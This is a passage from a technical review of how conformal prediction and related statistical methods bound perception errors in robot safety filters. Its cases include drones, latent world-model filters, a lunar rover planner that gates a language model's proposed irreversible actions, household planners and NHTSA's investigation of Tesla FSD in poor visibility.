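However, a limit on the total error rate can be useless. If a drone crashes in 2% of environments, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 2% of the time, but it misses every crash. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate limits on the share of failing runs with no alarm and the share of successful runs with a false alarm. The designer can weight missed failures more heavily in training, but this causes more false alarms. In their tests with a drone and a robot arm, in simulation and on hardware, the limits were close to the observed error rates.

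These limits can be used directly in a decomposed bound. Suppose a drone crashes in 20% of environments and the predictor misses at most 10% of those crashes. If stopping is always safe, the combined crash rate is at most 2%. Multiplying the two rates doesn't require assuming independence, because the 10% is a share of this drone's own crashes. But the 10% limit holds only for the steering policy used in training, while the guarantee from enlarging obstacles still holds if a team replaces the planner.

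### Rooms unlike the calibration rooms

Both methods require new environments to come from the same distribution as the ones used for calibration, so a margin calibrated on chairs is not justified for glass tables. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, object that a robot will eventually encounter something outside that distribution, and they list the enlarged boxes among the methods that would then fail.

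They propose a margin that grows when the vision network is unfamiliar with what the camera shows. One way to measure this is to train several networks from different starting weights and see how much their answers differ. On calibration data, Yun and Azizan find the largest ratio of actual error to this uncertainty score. In use, they multiply the ratio by the current score:

$$\text{margin} = \left(\max_{\text{calibration}} \frac{\text{error}}{\text{uncertainty}}\right) \times \text{current uncertainty}$$

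A safety filter then changes the steering so that the vehicle does not head for the obstacle, even if the estimate is off by the whole margin.

The adaptive margin was tested in two simulations. In the first, a small car with lidar was trained on small round obstacles and then faced much larger squares, triangles and stars. It crashed in 18% of trials without a margin and in none of 1,000 trials with the adaptive margin. In the second, a four-legged robot with an ordinary camera was trained on a sphere in clear, high-contrast scenes and then faced a cube in simulated fog. The adaptive margin reduced its crash rate from 97% to zero in 100 trials.

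How often the car got stuck depended on the uncertainty score. It got stuck in 66.3% of trials when the score was the disagreement between networks, and in 3.9% with SCOD, which needs only one network and less computation. The SCOD result also required discarding calibration images with unusual uncertainty scores. When Yun and Azizan kept nearly all of them, the share of trials in which the car reached its goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

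The margin may not have worked for the intended reason. In the more successful version, it contained the true distance to the unfamiliar obstacles only 20.6% of the time and the true angle 54.4% of the time. The car avoided the obstacles anyway, perhaps because many of the errors were harmless. Yun and Azizan promise only "empirical safety assurances", which depend on the uncertainty score detecting unfamiliar images. They compared their method with a filter that had no margin, so the tests do not show how a fixed conformal margin would have performed.

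### Different margins in different places

Even without a distribution shift, a guarantee of 85% can hide a group of rooms in which the robot nearly always fails. A single enlargement also treats all positions alike, so the worst view determines the margin everywhere. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the possible states into regions and calibrate each one separately. The score of a run in region $i$ is the largest perception error while the system is there. If the margin for that region may fail with probability $\alpha_i$, adding up the regions gives

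$$P(\text{error exceeds the local margin at any time}) \le \sum_i \alpha_i$$

The sum has one term per region instead of one per time step, so a longer run does not increase it if the calibration runs are equally long.

A test of this on the mountain car with blurred images used 2,000 runs for calibration and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions and a target of 95%, all perception errors stayed within their margins in 95.2% of test runs. The calculated range of positions the car might reach was 21% smaller than with the best time-varying margins, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the range was larger than with any of the time-varying margins. On a small racing car with lidar, the ranges were almost equal, and the car provably stayed 21 centimetres from the walls instead of 20.

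The formal guarantee for each region counts a run that never enters the region as a success, so it is not quite conditional on entering the region. If only 1% of runs enter a region, the margin there could fail in all of them and the guarantee would still hold with an $\alpha_i$ of 0.01. Geng and colleagues also let an algorithm divide the permitted failures among the regions to make the margins small, which can allow more failures where perception is poor.

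Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, instead divide cases into zones by danger. In their simulation, a wheeled robot follows another and must keep it in camera view. The vision network's errors are small when the leader is near the centre of the image and much larger near the edge, where even a small error can lose the leader. They therefore allow the error margin to fail in up to 1% of runs near the edge, 10% in between and 45% near the centre. Each limit is meant to hold among the runs that enter that zone.

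They calibrated the margins on 450 runs and tested each method in 100 trials:

| Margin | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Same everywhere, from the centre | 23% |
| Same everywhere, from the edge | 73% |
| Depends on the position in the view | 95% |

The small margin failed because the follower lost sight of the leader. The large margin often left the controller with no permitted command, so too much caution can cause failures as well as delays.

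The three failure probabilities add up to $0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.56$, so the theorem guarantees success in only 44% of runs, far below the 95%. Suganda and Hu explain that most of the sum comes from errors near the centre, which rarely make the follower lose the leader.

Even the 44% depends on an assumption that the worst-position score was designed to avoid. The theorem requires the calibration runs and later runs to use the same controller, but the final controller contains margins that did not exist until the calibration runs were over.

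## Safety filters that work inside a learned model of the camera images

The walking robot's guarantee relies on a floor plan with obstacles that the planner can enlarge. A floor plan cannot represent hazards such as a spilled bag of sweets or an overheated pan. For tasks with such hazards, researchers train a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the internal state or *latent*, and predicts how an action will change it. A *latent safety filter* is a shield that uses the internal state to either accept the planner's proposed action or replace it with a fallback such as braking. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the method for robots that have images but no access to the true state.

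### Learning to refuse from labelled images

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of these filters. An encoder turns the image into an internal state $z$, a dynamics network predicts the next state $z'$ after an action $a$, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ gives a negative score to states that look like failures. The classifier learns from recorded images in which a person has marked the failures, such as images with sweets on the table.

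A classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened, so the filter also needs a value function that looks ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\{\,\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\,\}$$

$V$ is the lowest score the robot will receive from now on if it always takes the safest action. If $V$ is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. Reinforcement learning estimates $V$ and the fallback policy together, using only sequences that the world model generates.

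Each of these steps can introduce errors. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out that a value function trained only on the fallback's cautious actions gives poor estimates for the bolder actions it has to evaluate in use. They add the task policy's actions to the training data, but acknowledge that the learned parts still rule out a formal guarantee. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate their score for similarity to a failure, then apply the resulting threshold to $V$. They have not calibrated $V$ itself and assume its errors are small.

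### A limit that holds for any internal state

A guarantee is possible if the calibration covers the score that the filter uses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. The robot's motion sensors report the ball's position and speed, but a block placed at random in the maze appears only in the camera images. An action counts as a hazard if it or the braking that follows makes the ball hit the block or a wall.

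A classifier gives each proposed action a risk score, and the filter refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Mootz and colleagues sort the scores of $n$ known hazards and take the one at position

$$k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding down. As in split conformal prediction generally, if a new hazard is exchangeable with the known ones, the filter accepts it with probability at most $\delta$. With 598 hazards and $\delta = 0.02$, $k$ is 11 and the limit is 11/599, or 1.8%. All 598 hazards came from different episodes, so near-identical moments do not count as separate trials.

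As with the enlarged obstacles, the guarantee does not depend on good perception. A filter that assigned scores at random would still accept only about 2% of hazards, but it would also accept only about 2% of safe actions. In general, a filter with no information about danger accepts safe and unsafe actions at the same rate, $\delta$, so its false rejection rate is $1 - \delta$.

The limit applies to one hazardous action at a time. If 16.8% of proposed actions are hazardous, as in the recorded data, the filter accepts a hazardous action in at most 0.34% of steps. Over an episode of 60 actions, these limits add up to 20%. The guarantee also needs a safe fallback. Braking is one here because a ball that can stop safely now can still do so after one step of braking.

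### Safe actions that share a cell with a hazard

An encoder may give nearly the same internal state to a scene in which an action is safe and to one in which it is a hazard. To measure how often this happens, Mootz and colleagues sort recorded actions into *cells*, each containing similar actions taken from similar internal states. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, then

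$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

For example, suppose that 100 safe actions and 20 hazards fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 15 |

Only cell B is mixed, so the overlap is 30/100, or 0.3. A filter that makes a single decision per cell can accept cell B, and with it a quarter of all hazards, or refuse it and lose 30% of the safe actions. The overlap is the smallest false rejection rate that such a filter can have on these data if it accepts no hazards, because it has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard but does not have to refuse any others.

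The measure is crude, because cell B would count in full even if it held only one hazard. It also depends on cell size. If every cell held only one action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so a comparison of encoders needs equally fine cells. A real filter can do better than the overlap suggests, because its classifier can separate actions within a cell.

### Three ways to use the safety labels

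Mootz and colleagues compared three existing designs. In the first, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier on top of it learns from the labels. In the second, the labels also enter the training of the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder, trained only on the labels, for the filter to use. The planner was the same in all three, and $\delta$ was 2%:

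| | Plain world model | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

The false acceptance rates are nearly equal, so they don't show which encoder retains information about the block. Ranking the designs by collision rate puts them in the wrong order. The world model trained with labels had the fewest collisions because its filter left the ball stranded in 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of these goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. A low false acceptance rate is therefore not evidence of good perception unless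 the false rejection rate is reported with it.

The 2% limit is also marginal, meaning that it applies to all hazards taken together rather than to each kind. The filter on the plain world model meets it overall while accepting 15.3% of the hazards that involve the block, because most hazards involve only walls. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the plain world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116, because the encoder had dropped the block even though it was in the images. With the separate encoder, the filter decided correctly for both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

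The false rejection rate does not measure perception alone either, because it also depends on how well the classifier has learned. When the same kind of classifier received the true state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, which is more than with the separate encoder and not much less than with the world model that had lost the block. The rate also depends on the limit. At $\delta = 0.2$, all three designs refused about 4% of safe actions.

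These results come from one simulated maze. The hazards used for calibration came from random actions, so the 2% limit does not formally cover the actions the planner proposed in the goal-reaching test. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Full and empty bottles

A real robot arm showed the same trade-off. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had it tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can detect a spill but cannot tell beforehand whether the bottle is full. One world model used only the camera, while the other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Kim and colleagues calibrated both filters on 50 spills, with a target of at most 12% false acceptances, and then ran 50 trials with each kind of bottle:

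| Pouring motions allowed | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (spills rice) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Each filter let seven full bottles spill, which is consistent with the 12% target in a sample this small. But the camera-only filter allowed harmless pours hardly more often than harmful ones, so it distinguished them little better than chance. The touch sensor's benefit appears only in the row for empty bottles.

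In another task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. An ordinary camera gives little information about temperature. When the world model was trained only on ordinary camera images, the learned fallback left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials, so rejecting the planned action didn't help. When the world model also received infrared images, the fallback lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A bound for the robot with only the ordinary camera would need a separate term for harm after a rejection.

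A third version used infrared images only during training, when the world model had to predict them from ordinary ones. It also lifted the pan every time, but at widely varying temperatures. The extra training apparently taught the robot to respond to overheating by lifting the pan, but not to tell reliably when the pan was too hot.

### Adjusting to wrong predictions

Even if the encoder keeps everything relevant, the world model may predict the next state wrongly. The filter by Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measures these errors while the robot works. At each step, it compares the predicted state $\hat z_t$ with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new image:

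$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$$

The filter then evaluates the next action using the lowest value of $V$ within some radius of the new prediction. As long as the predictions are accurate, the radius stays small and the filter rarely intervenes.

The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data that are not exchangeable. Split conformal prediction uses a fixed failure probability $\alpha$ to choose a margin from past errors. The adaptive version changes this probability after every step:

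$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Each error that exceeds the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the next radius, and each error that doesn't raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes cancel when one error in five exceeds the radius, which keeps the long-run rate of such errors near 20%.

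The first test of the adaptive filter used a simulated car that entered a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) monitors disagreement among several prediction networks. On the slippery patch, the networks all made the same wrong prediction, so this filter did not react and the car crashed. The measured prediction error rose at once, and the adaptive filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

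In 480 replayed runs on hardware, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images arrived ten frames (two thirds of a second) late, the adaptive filter still prevented a substantial number of failures, twice as many as the best of three other filters. In a simulated task near a fragile vase, however, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures under changed conditions because it often left the task unfinished. Comparing failures alone would therefore be misleading here too.

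### What an average over time promises

Gibbs and Candès proved that after $T$ steps, the share of errors outside the radius differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

if $\alpha_1 = \alpha$. This holds for any sequence of data. With Cao and Bansal's settings it equals $17/T$.

The proof needs a radius that can grow without limit, whereas Cao and Bansal cap theirs to keep the filter from considering physically meaningless states. They set the cap on 100 calibration runs so that, with 95% probability, at most 10% of the errors in a new run exceed it. Altogether, with at least 95% probability,

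$$\text{share of steps with an error outside the radius} \le 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}$$

Over 100 steps the limit is 47%, and it never falls below 30%. For the real arm, the settings give a limit of $0.45 + 17/T$, which holds with only 75% probability.

The limit also does not restrict when the errors occur. They could all come just before a collision, when conditions suddenly change. A rule that ignored the data and repeatedly used an infinite radius for four steps and a radius of zero on the fifth would also keep the average error rate at 20%. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the original adaptive method has a guarantee over short periods only under strong assumptions, such as a known amount of change in the data.

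Enforcing the average strictly can make individual moments less reliable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied how quickly a method can force the average towards its target without losing accuracy at each step when the data are stable. If the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, a method can match the usual accuracy of split conformal prediction. The rule with a fixed $\lambda$ forces the deviation to shrink as $1/T$, and its momentary failure rate keeps fluctuating even if conditions never change.

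Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter's interventions may make new runs unlike the calibration runs, in which case the 95% figure no longer holds.

In their October 2026 survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn against mixing up different kinds of assurance. Some shields have a proof for a simplified model, others have a proof for disturbances up to a certain size, and others have only hardware tests. They write that these "should not share an unqualified safety label". The percentages for latent filters also measure different things. The 2% in the maze is a share of hazardous actions, so it can serve as the false acceptance rate in a decomposed bound. The 20% for the robot arm is a share of time steps with a large prediction error, and converting it into a probability of harm requires further evidence.

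### Losses that prediction errors do not reveal

The prediction error compares two internal states, so anything the encoder drops is missing from both. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) illustrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a four-metre track. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. Two runs with the same pole movement but different cart movements produce identical internal states, actions and prediction errors, so no monitor that reads only the internal states and actions can distinguish them. One cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds.

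The study also trained 60 encoders that received the true state instead of images. Half were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable. To measure what the encoders lost, the study estimated how much safety, scored from 0 at the edge of the track to 1 at its centre, can vary between situations with nearly the same internal state. The median variation was 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for the others. However, the average prediction error was 0.96 for the ordinary encoders and 1.29 for the others, with widely overlapping ranges. Choosing encoders by low prediction error would therefore, if anything, have favoured those that had lost the cart's position.

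## A lunar robot planner whose sensing error was measured

The internal state in a latent safety filter is a list of numbers, so it is hard to tell which facts it has lost. If a planner instead stores its knowledge as plain statements, such as "the landing stand is empty", testers can count its errors by comparing each statement with the truth. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, tested such a planner on a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A large language model proposes the rover's actions, and a separate program called Thoth decides which to carry out. Huang and colleagues proved that Thoth never executes a hazardous action if its sensed facts are correct, and measured how often those facts were wrong.

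### Irreversible actions need evidence

Thoth marks each of about 360 statements as true, false or undecided. It starts from a few trusted facts, such as surveyed locations. After that, only measurements can change a mark, not the language model's claims or the base's inventory record.

Most of the rover's actions are reversible, so acting on a wrong assumption only wastes time. Two are irreversible. Pulling a module out of a powered unit ruins the connector, and cargo locks into place when the rover hands it over. Thoth permits a reversible action unless one of its preconditions is marked false, but it permits an irreversible action only if every precondition is marked true. If one is undecided, Thoth first requests the quickest measurements that would settle it. Reading an item's serial plate takes 5.7 seconds. Removing a powered module also requires permission from Earth, which takes about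 five minutes to get and which Thoth treats as another precondition to check.

The theorem holds for any planner and any inventory record, however wrong:

$$\text{Thoth starts irreversible action } a \text{ at time } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{all preconditions of } a \text{ are true at } t$$

The proof is by induction. The initial marks are correct, and every later mark either comes from a measurement, which is correct by assumption, or is "undecided", which cannot be wrong. So every statement marked true is true, and an irreversible action relies only on statements marked true. The theorem also assumes that each action changes only what its description lists, and that nothing else changes between the last equipment reading and the action.

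### Forty wrong values

The error count comes from 121 runs of 16 repair and delivery missions. Thoth used the rule above in 58 of the runs and a stricter or laxer one in the rest. The rover, its cameras and the base were all simulated in Isaac Sim, although Huang and colleagues write of errors measured "on the rover". Using the simulator's own records as ground truth does at least avoid the labelling errors that limit tests on real images.

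Of 5,537 sensed values, 40 were wrong, which gives an error rate $\eta$ of 0.0072. The exact 95% binomial interval runs from 0.0052 to 0.0098.

That interval is too narrow, because the values are not independent. On the harder missions, a typical run spent enough time on sensing for two to four plate reads. At three reads per run, each read would have produced about 13 values, which matches the number of labelled items in the base. Most of these values are probably easy ones, such as "this item is not here". If values from the same read have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to roughly 0.3% to 1.6%. The error rate could be higher still for whether the stand is occupied, which is the one statement that matters before a handover.

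The average also combines very different sources:

| Source | Values | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-plate read | 4,709 | 27 | 0.57% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Rover's own position | 684 | 9 | 1.32% | 0.6–2.5% |
| Held-item camera (holding or empty) | 64 | 3 | 4.69% | 1–13% |
| Arm position | 64 | 0 | 0% | 0–6% |
| Question to a vision-language model | 14 | 0 | 0% | 0–23% |
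| Held-item check | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1–99% |

Plate reads make up 85% of the values, so $\eta$ is mostly the error rate for reading square barcodes. The vision-language model, which does the much harder task of interpreting an unlabelled scene, contributed only 14 values.

The rare sources can matter most. If the gripper already holds the cargo, the rover identifies it by putting it down, reading the plate and picking it up again. Thoth ordered this held-item check before two handovers. The table has only two values from such checks, and one was wrong. No hazardous action followed, but a bound for that kind of handover could not use the 0.72% figure.

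The table has no row for telemetry, the data equipment sends about its own state. Yet telemetry determines whether a unit counts as powered, and therefore whether Thoth treats pulling out a module as irreversible. If telemetry showed a powered unit as off, the strict rule would not apply.

### What abstention gains and costs

After each action, Thoth uses measurements to judge whether each intended effect occurred, and it may abstain when the measurements are inconclusive. Abstaining can lower the error rate without any improvement in the sensor. Suppose a sensor that answers every time is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If it could abstain, and did so in 200 cases that included 45 of the 50 errors, only 5 of its 800 answers would be wrong, and its error rate would fall from 5% to 0.6%. An error rate of this kind means little without the abstention rate, because a sensor that always abstained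 would never be wrong.

Thoth's conclusive judgments disagreed with the simulator in 0.26% of cases, and it abstained on 3.8% of all judgments. The overall abstention rate is low mainly because nearly three quarters of the judgments are about docking, and those are almost always conclusive. Thoth abstained on 33% of judgments about picking up an item, 41% about pressing a button and 59% about removing a module.

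An abstention leaves the statement undecided, which delays the rover but does not make it less safe. Usually the rover only has to read one plate. In one delivery mission, however, it had already picked up the cargo and needed an empty gripper to read a plate, so it took about eight minutes to put the cargo back, read the plate and pick the cargo up again. In another run the rover finished its task but could not obtain the evidence, so Thoth never reported success.

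The laxer rule permits any action whose preconditions are not marked false, even if some are "undecided". Under this rule, with the same language model, the planner executed eight hazardous actions in 36 runs, including six handovers onto an occupied stand.

### How much error the rule tolerates

The theorem does not cover cases where $\eta$ is above zero. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a simpler simulation without images, in which each sensed value is wrong with probability $\eta$. In 1,000 trials per setting, they found no hazardous actions at five values of $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.02, two hazardous actions at 0.05, and four at 0.1.

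The rate stays low because a wrong value does harm only in one direction. A precondition of an irreversible action has to be false, and the sensor has to report it as true:

$$P(\text{hazard}) \le \sum_i P(\text{precondition } i \text{ false}) \times P(\text{sensed as true} \mid \text{false})$$

If the stand is occupied in 5% of deliveries and the rover misreads an occupied stand as free 10% of the time, it makes this error in 0.5% of deliveries. Misreading a free stand as occupied only causes a delay. The measured $\eta$ combines both kinds of error, so it does not give the formula's second factor, the rate at which the rover misreads occupied stands.

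Zero hazards in 1,000 trials is still consistent with a hazard rate of up to 0.3% per trial. The simulation also draws every error independently, whereas a shadow across a plate could spoil every attempt to read it. Shadows are the main concern at this site because it is half a degree from the lunar pole, where the Sun never rises much above two degrees. Huang and colleagues fixed the Sun at 12 degrees above the horizon, and they name low-angle shadows and correlated visual errors as next steps. Until that work is done, $\eta$ describes only this simulated rover on these 16 missions under the simulated lighting.

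The full simulation had no hazardous actions in the 58 runs with Thoth's own rule. By the usual calculation, this gives a 95% upper limit of 5% on the probability of a hazardous action per run. Only 31 of those runs were on missions that call for an irreversible action, and for these the limit is 9%. The language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, the researchers inserted four more such proposals, and Thoth applied its rule to withhold all 23.

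"Hazardous" also has a narrow meaning here. The rover dropped an item ten times in 196 pick and place actions, and it cannot pick anything up from the ground. Five of the 58 runs ended with an item lost this way. Picking and placing count as reversible, so the hazardous actions do not include these losses, though losing a base's only spare battery would surely be harmful.

### A household planner with a corrected scene description

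The planner by Wu and colleagues also applies a logical check to a language model's plans, this time for kitchen tasks. The check combines 114 rules and general facts with a description of the scene and simulates the plan step by step. If the plan would put a metal pot in a running microwave, the language model receives an explanation and tries again, perhaps with a glass bowl.

On 210 simulated tasks, the planner's reported hazardous action rate was 0%. It failed to reject 12.1% of inherently unsafe tasks and wrongly refused 20.2% of safe ones. The planner could accept unsafe tasks and still have a 0% rate because the rate refers to dangerous actions in the final plans, and a plan for an unsafe task may leave out the dangerous step.

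To produce the scene descriptions, Wu and colleagues ran their vision system on three to five views of each scene and merged the results with a script. A human expert then corrected the remaining errors. The team did this to test the reasoning separately from perception. Like Huang and colleagues' theorem, the 0% therefore describes what happens when the facts are right.

In a separate test on 30 scenes, the vision system's object labels had an F1 score of 76.3%. This score combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of real objects that the system reports. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss about 24% of the real objects. The score doesn't cover materials or states such as "metal" or "hot", which many of the rules depend on, so it cannot serve as the perception error rate in a safety bound.

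Wu and colleagues tested the check with faulty descriptions in three scenarios: a plate listed as both plastic and metallic, a spray bottle with unknown contents, and a missing knife that the task required. The planner responded safely every time. But each fault leaves a contradiction or a gap that logic can detect. If the vision system overlooks a bottle of bleach, the remaining description is still consistent, so logic alone can't detect the omission.

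Such oversights are common. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test of multimodal language models on household tasks, found that failing to detect a hazard was the second most frequent failure, after ignoring a hazard the model had already identified. Position errors matter too. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a real robot arm whose software checks each motion against a reconstructed scene. Clutter and partly hidden objects increased the position errors, so the software checked motions against a scene that differed from the real one.

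### A probability for hazards the robot has not detected

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) includes such oversights in its bound. In its framework, CORE, a vision-language model uses the camera image to name places to avoid, such as the area around a wet floor sign. A second network locates these places, and a safety filter keeps the robot out of them.

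Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest unsafe region that the robot has not detected, and define

$$D = \frac{c}{r + \ell}$$

with positive constants $c$ and $\ell$. $D$ grows as the robot approaches the region and reaches $c/\ell$ on contact. Driving towards the region raises the expected value of $D$, while each new image lowers it, because the image may reveal the region. The theorem requires the robot to take enough images to keep

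$$\mathbb{E}[D] \le (\delta - \gamma)\,\frac{c}{\ell}$$

The probability of *ever* entering an unsafe region is then at most $\delta$. This follows from Ville's inequality: if a non-negative quantity is never expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches $N$ times its starting value is at most $1/N$. Unlike the sum for the lane-keeping car, this bound doesn't increase with every image. The term $\gamma$ is the share of situations in which the assumed detection rate does not hold, for example because the model never recognises a certain sign.

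Ravichandran and colleagues tested the vision-language model on 100 images. It correctly identified unsafe regions in 85% of cases, but they used a cautious lower limit of 75%. At the robot's top speed, the model can process three images while the robot covers four metres. Three independent attempts all fail with a probability of $0.25^3$, or 1.6%. On this basis they obtained $\delta = 0.1$, a guarantee that at least 90% of trajectories are safe.

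The guarantee depends on how the misses are distributed. The main text assigns a third of the permitted risk to $\gamma$, but the calculation in the appendix sets $\gamma$ to zero, which Ravichandran and colleagues call "not conservative". If the model instead fails persistently in a quarter of situations, further images don't help in those situations and the guarantee falls to 75%. In two simulated runs, misses lasted so long that the model recognised the danger too late. In one of them, it had overlooked a wet floor sign in plain view.

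In simulation, the robot stayed safe in 28 of 30 tasks designed to lead it into danger. A real four-legged robot did so in 13 of 15. Both results are consistent with a 10% failure rate, but the 95% upper confidence limits on the failure rate are about 20% and 36%, so neither result shows that the rate is as low as 10%. The real robot failed four times across safe and unsafe tasks, and three of those failures came from misidentified objects or from hazards marked in the wrong place. The detection rate in the theorem comes only from the vision-language model's answers, so the 90% guarantee doesn't account for hazards that the model names correctly but the robot maps in the wrong place.

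## Camera-only driving in glare, fog and dust

Huang and colleagues could count their rover's sensing errors because the simulator recorded the ground truth. Nobody records the ground truth on a public road, so people usually discover a perception error only if the car crashes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while a human driver supervises. The US road safety agency NHTSA is investigating whether FSD warns the driver in time when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images. The warning software corresponds to the check in a decomposed safety bound.

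### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. This is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, still with one death. The agency learned of two crashes from Tesla and the other seven from mandatory crash reports or the press.

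In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, which could involve almost any part of the car. In 2026 it was also narrowed to a failure of the *degradation detection system*, the software that should recognise when the cameras are impaired and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

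Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions. When NHTSA closed the first phase, it wrote that in each of these crashes FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So a miss by the vision system coincided with a false acceptance by the monitor. The agency describes its view of the monitor as a concern raised by the available data and has not concluded that the cars are defective.

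### What the monitor has to do

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. When the company began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed the monitor, which checks the cameras, and installed it through a software update, according to NHTSA.

Three things have to go wrong before a miss causes harm. FSD misses a hazard ($E$), the monitor gives no timely warning ($A$), and the driver doesn't step in unprompted ($D$). The probability of all three is

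$$P(E)\,P(A \mid E)\,P(D \mid E, A)$$

The last factor, the share of drivers who fail to act when FSD has missed something and the monitor is silent, could be high. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. The agency's first letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), had already raised the possibility that drivers don't realise they are responsible for judging whether conditions suit the system. Low sun can also dazzle the driver at the same time as it impairs the cameras.

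A warning must come early enough for the driver to stop. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres per second. If the driver needs two seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after about 118 metres, so the alert must come at least four seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. An alert one second before impact counts as a false acceptance for the purpose of the bound, even though a test that compares the monitor's output with labelled images would count it as a success.

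### Glare as a common cause

Some kinds of glare make FSD likely to miss a car and also make the monitor likely to fail to detect poor visibility. Estimating $P(E)$ and $P(A \mid E)$ separately, from how often each failure occurs in poor visibility, can therefore be misleading.

Suppose a fleet approaches a slower car 1,000 times in poor visibility. In 950 of these approaches the haze is obvious. In the other 50, low sun washes out the patch of road that contains the car, while the rest of the image looks normal. Within each group, let the two failures be independent:

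| | Obvious haze | Deceptive glare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| FSD misses the car | 19 | 40 | 59 |
| Monitor gives no warning | 19 | 40 | 59 |
| Both | 0.4 | 32 | 32.4 |

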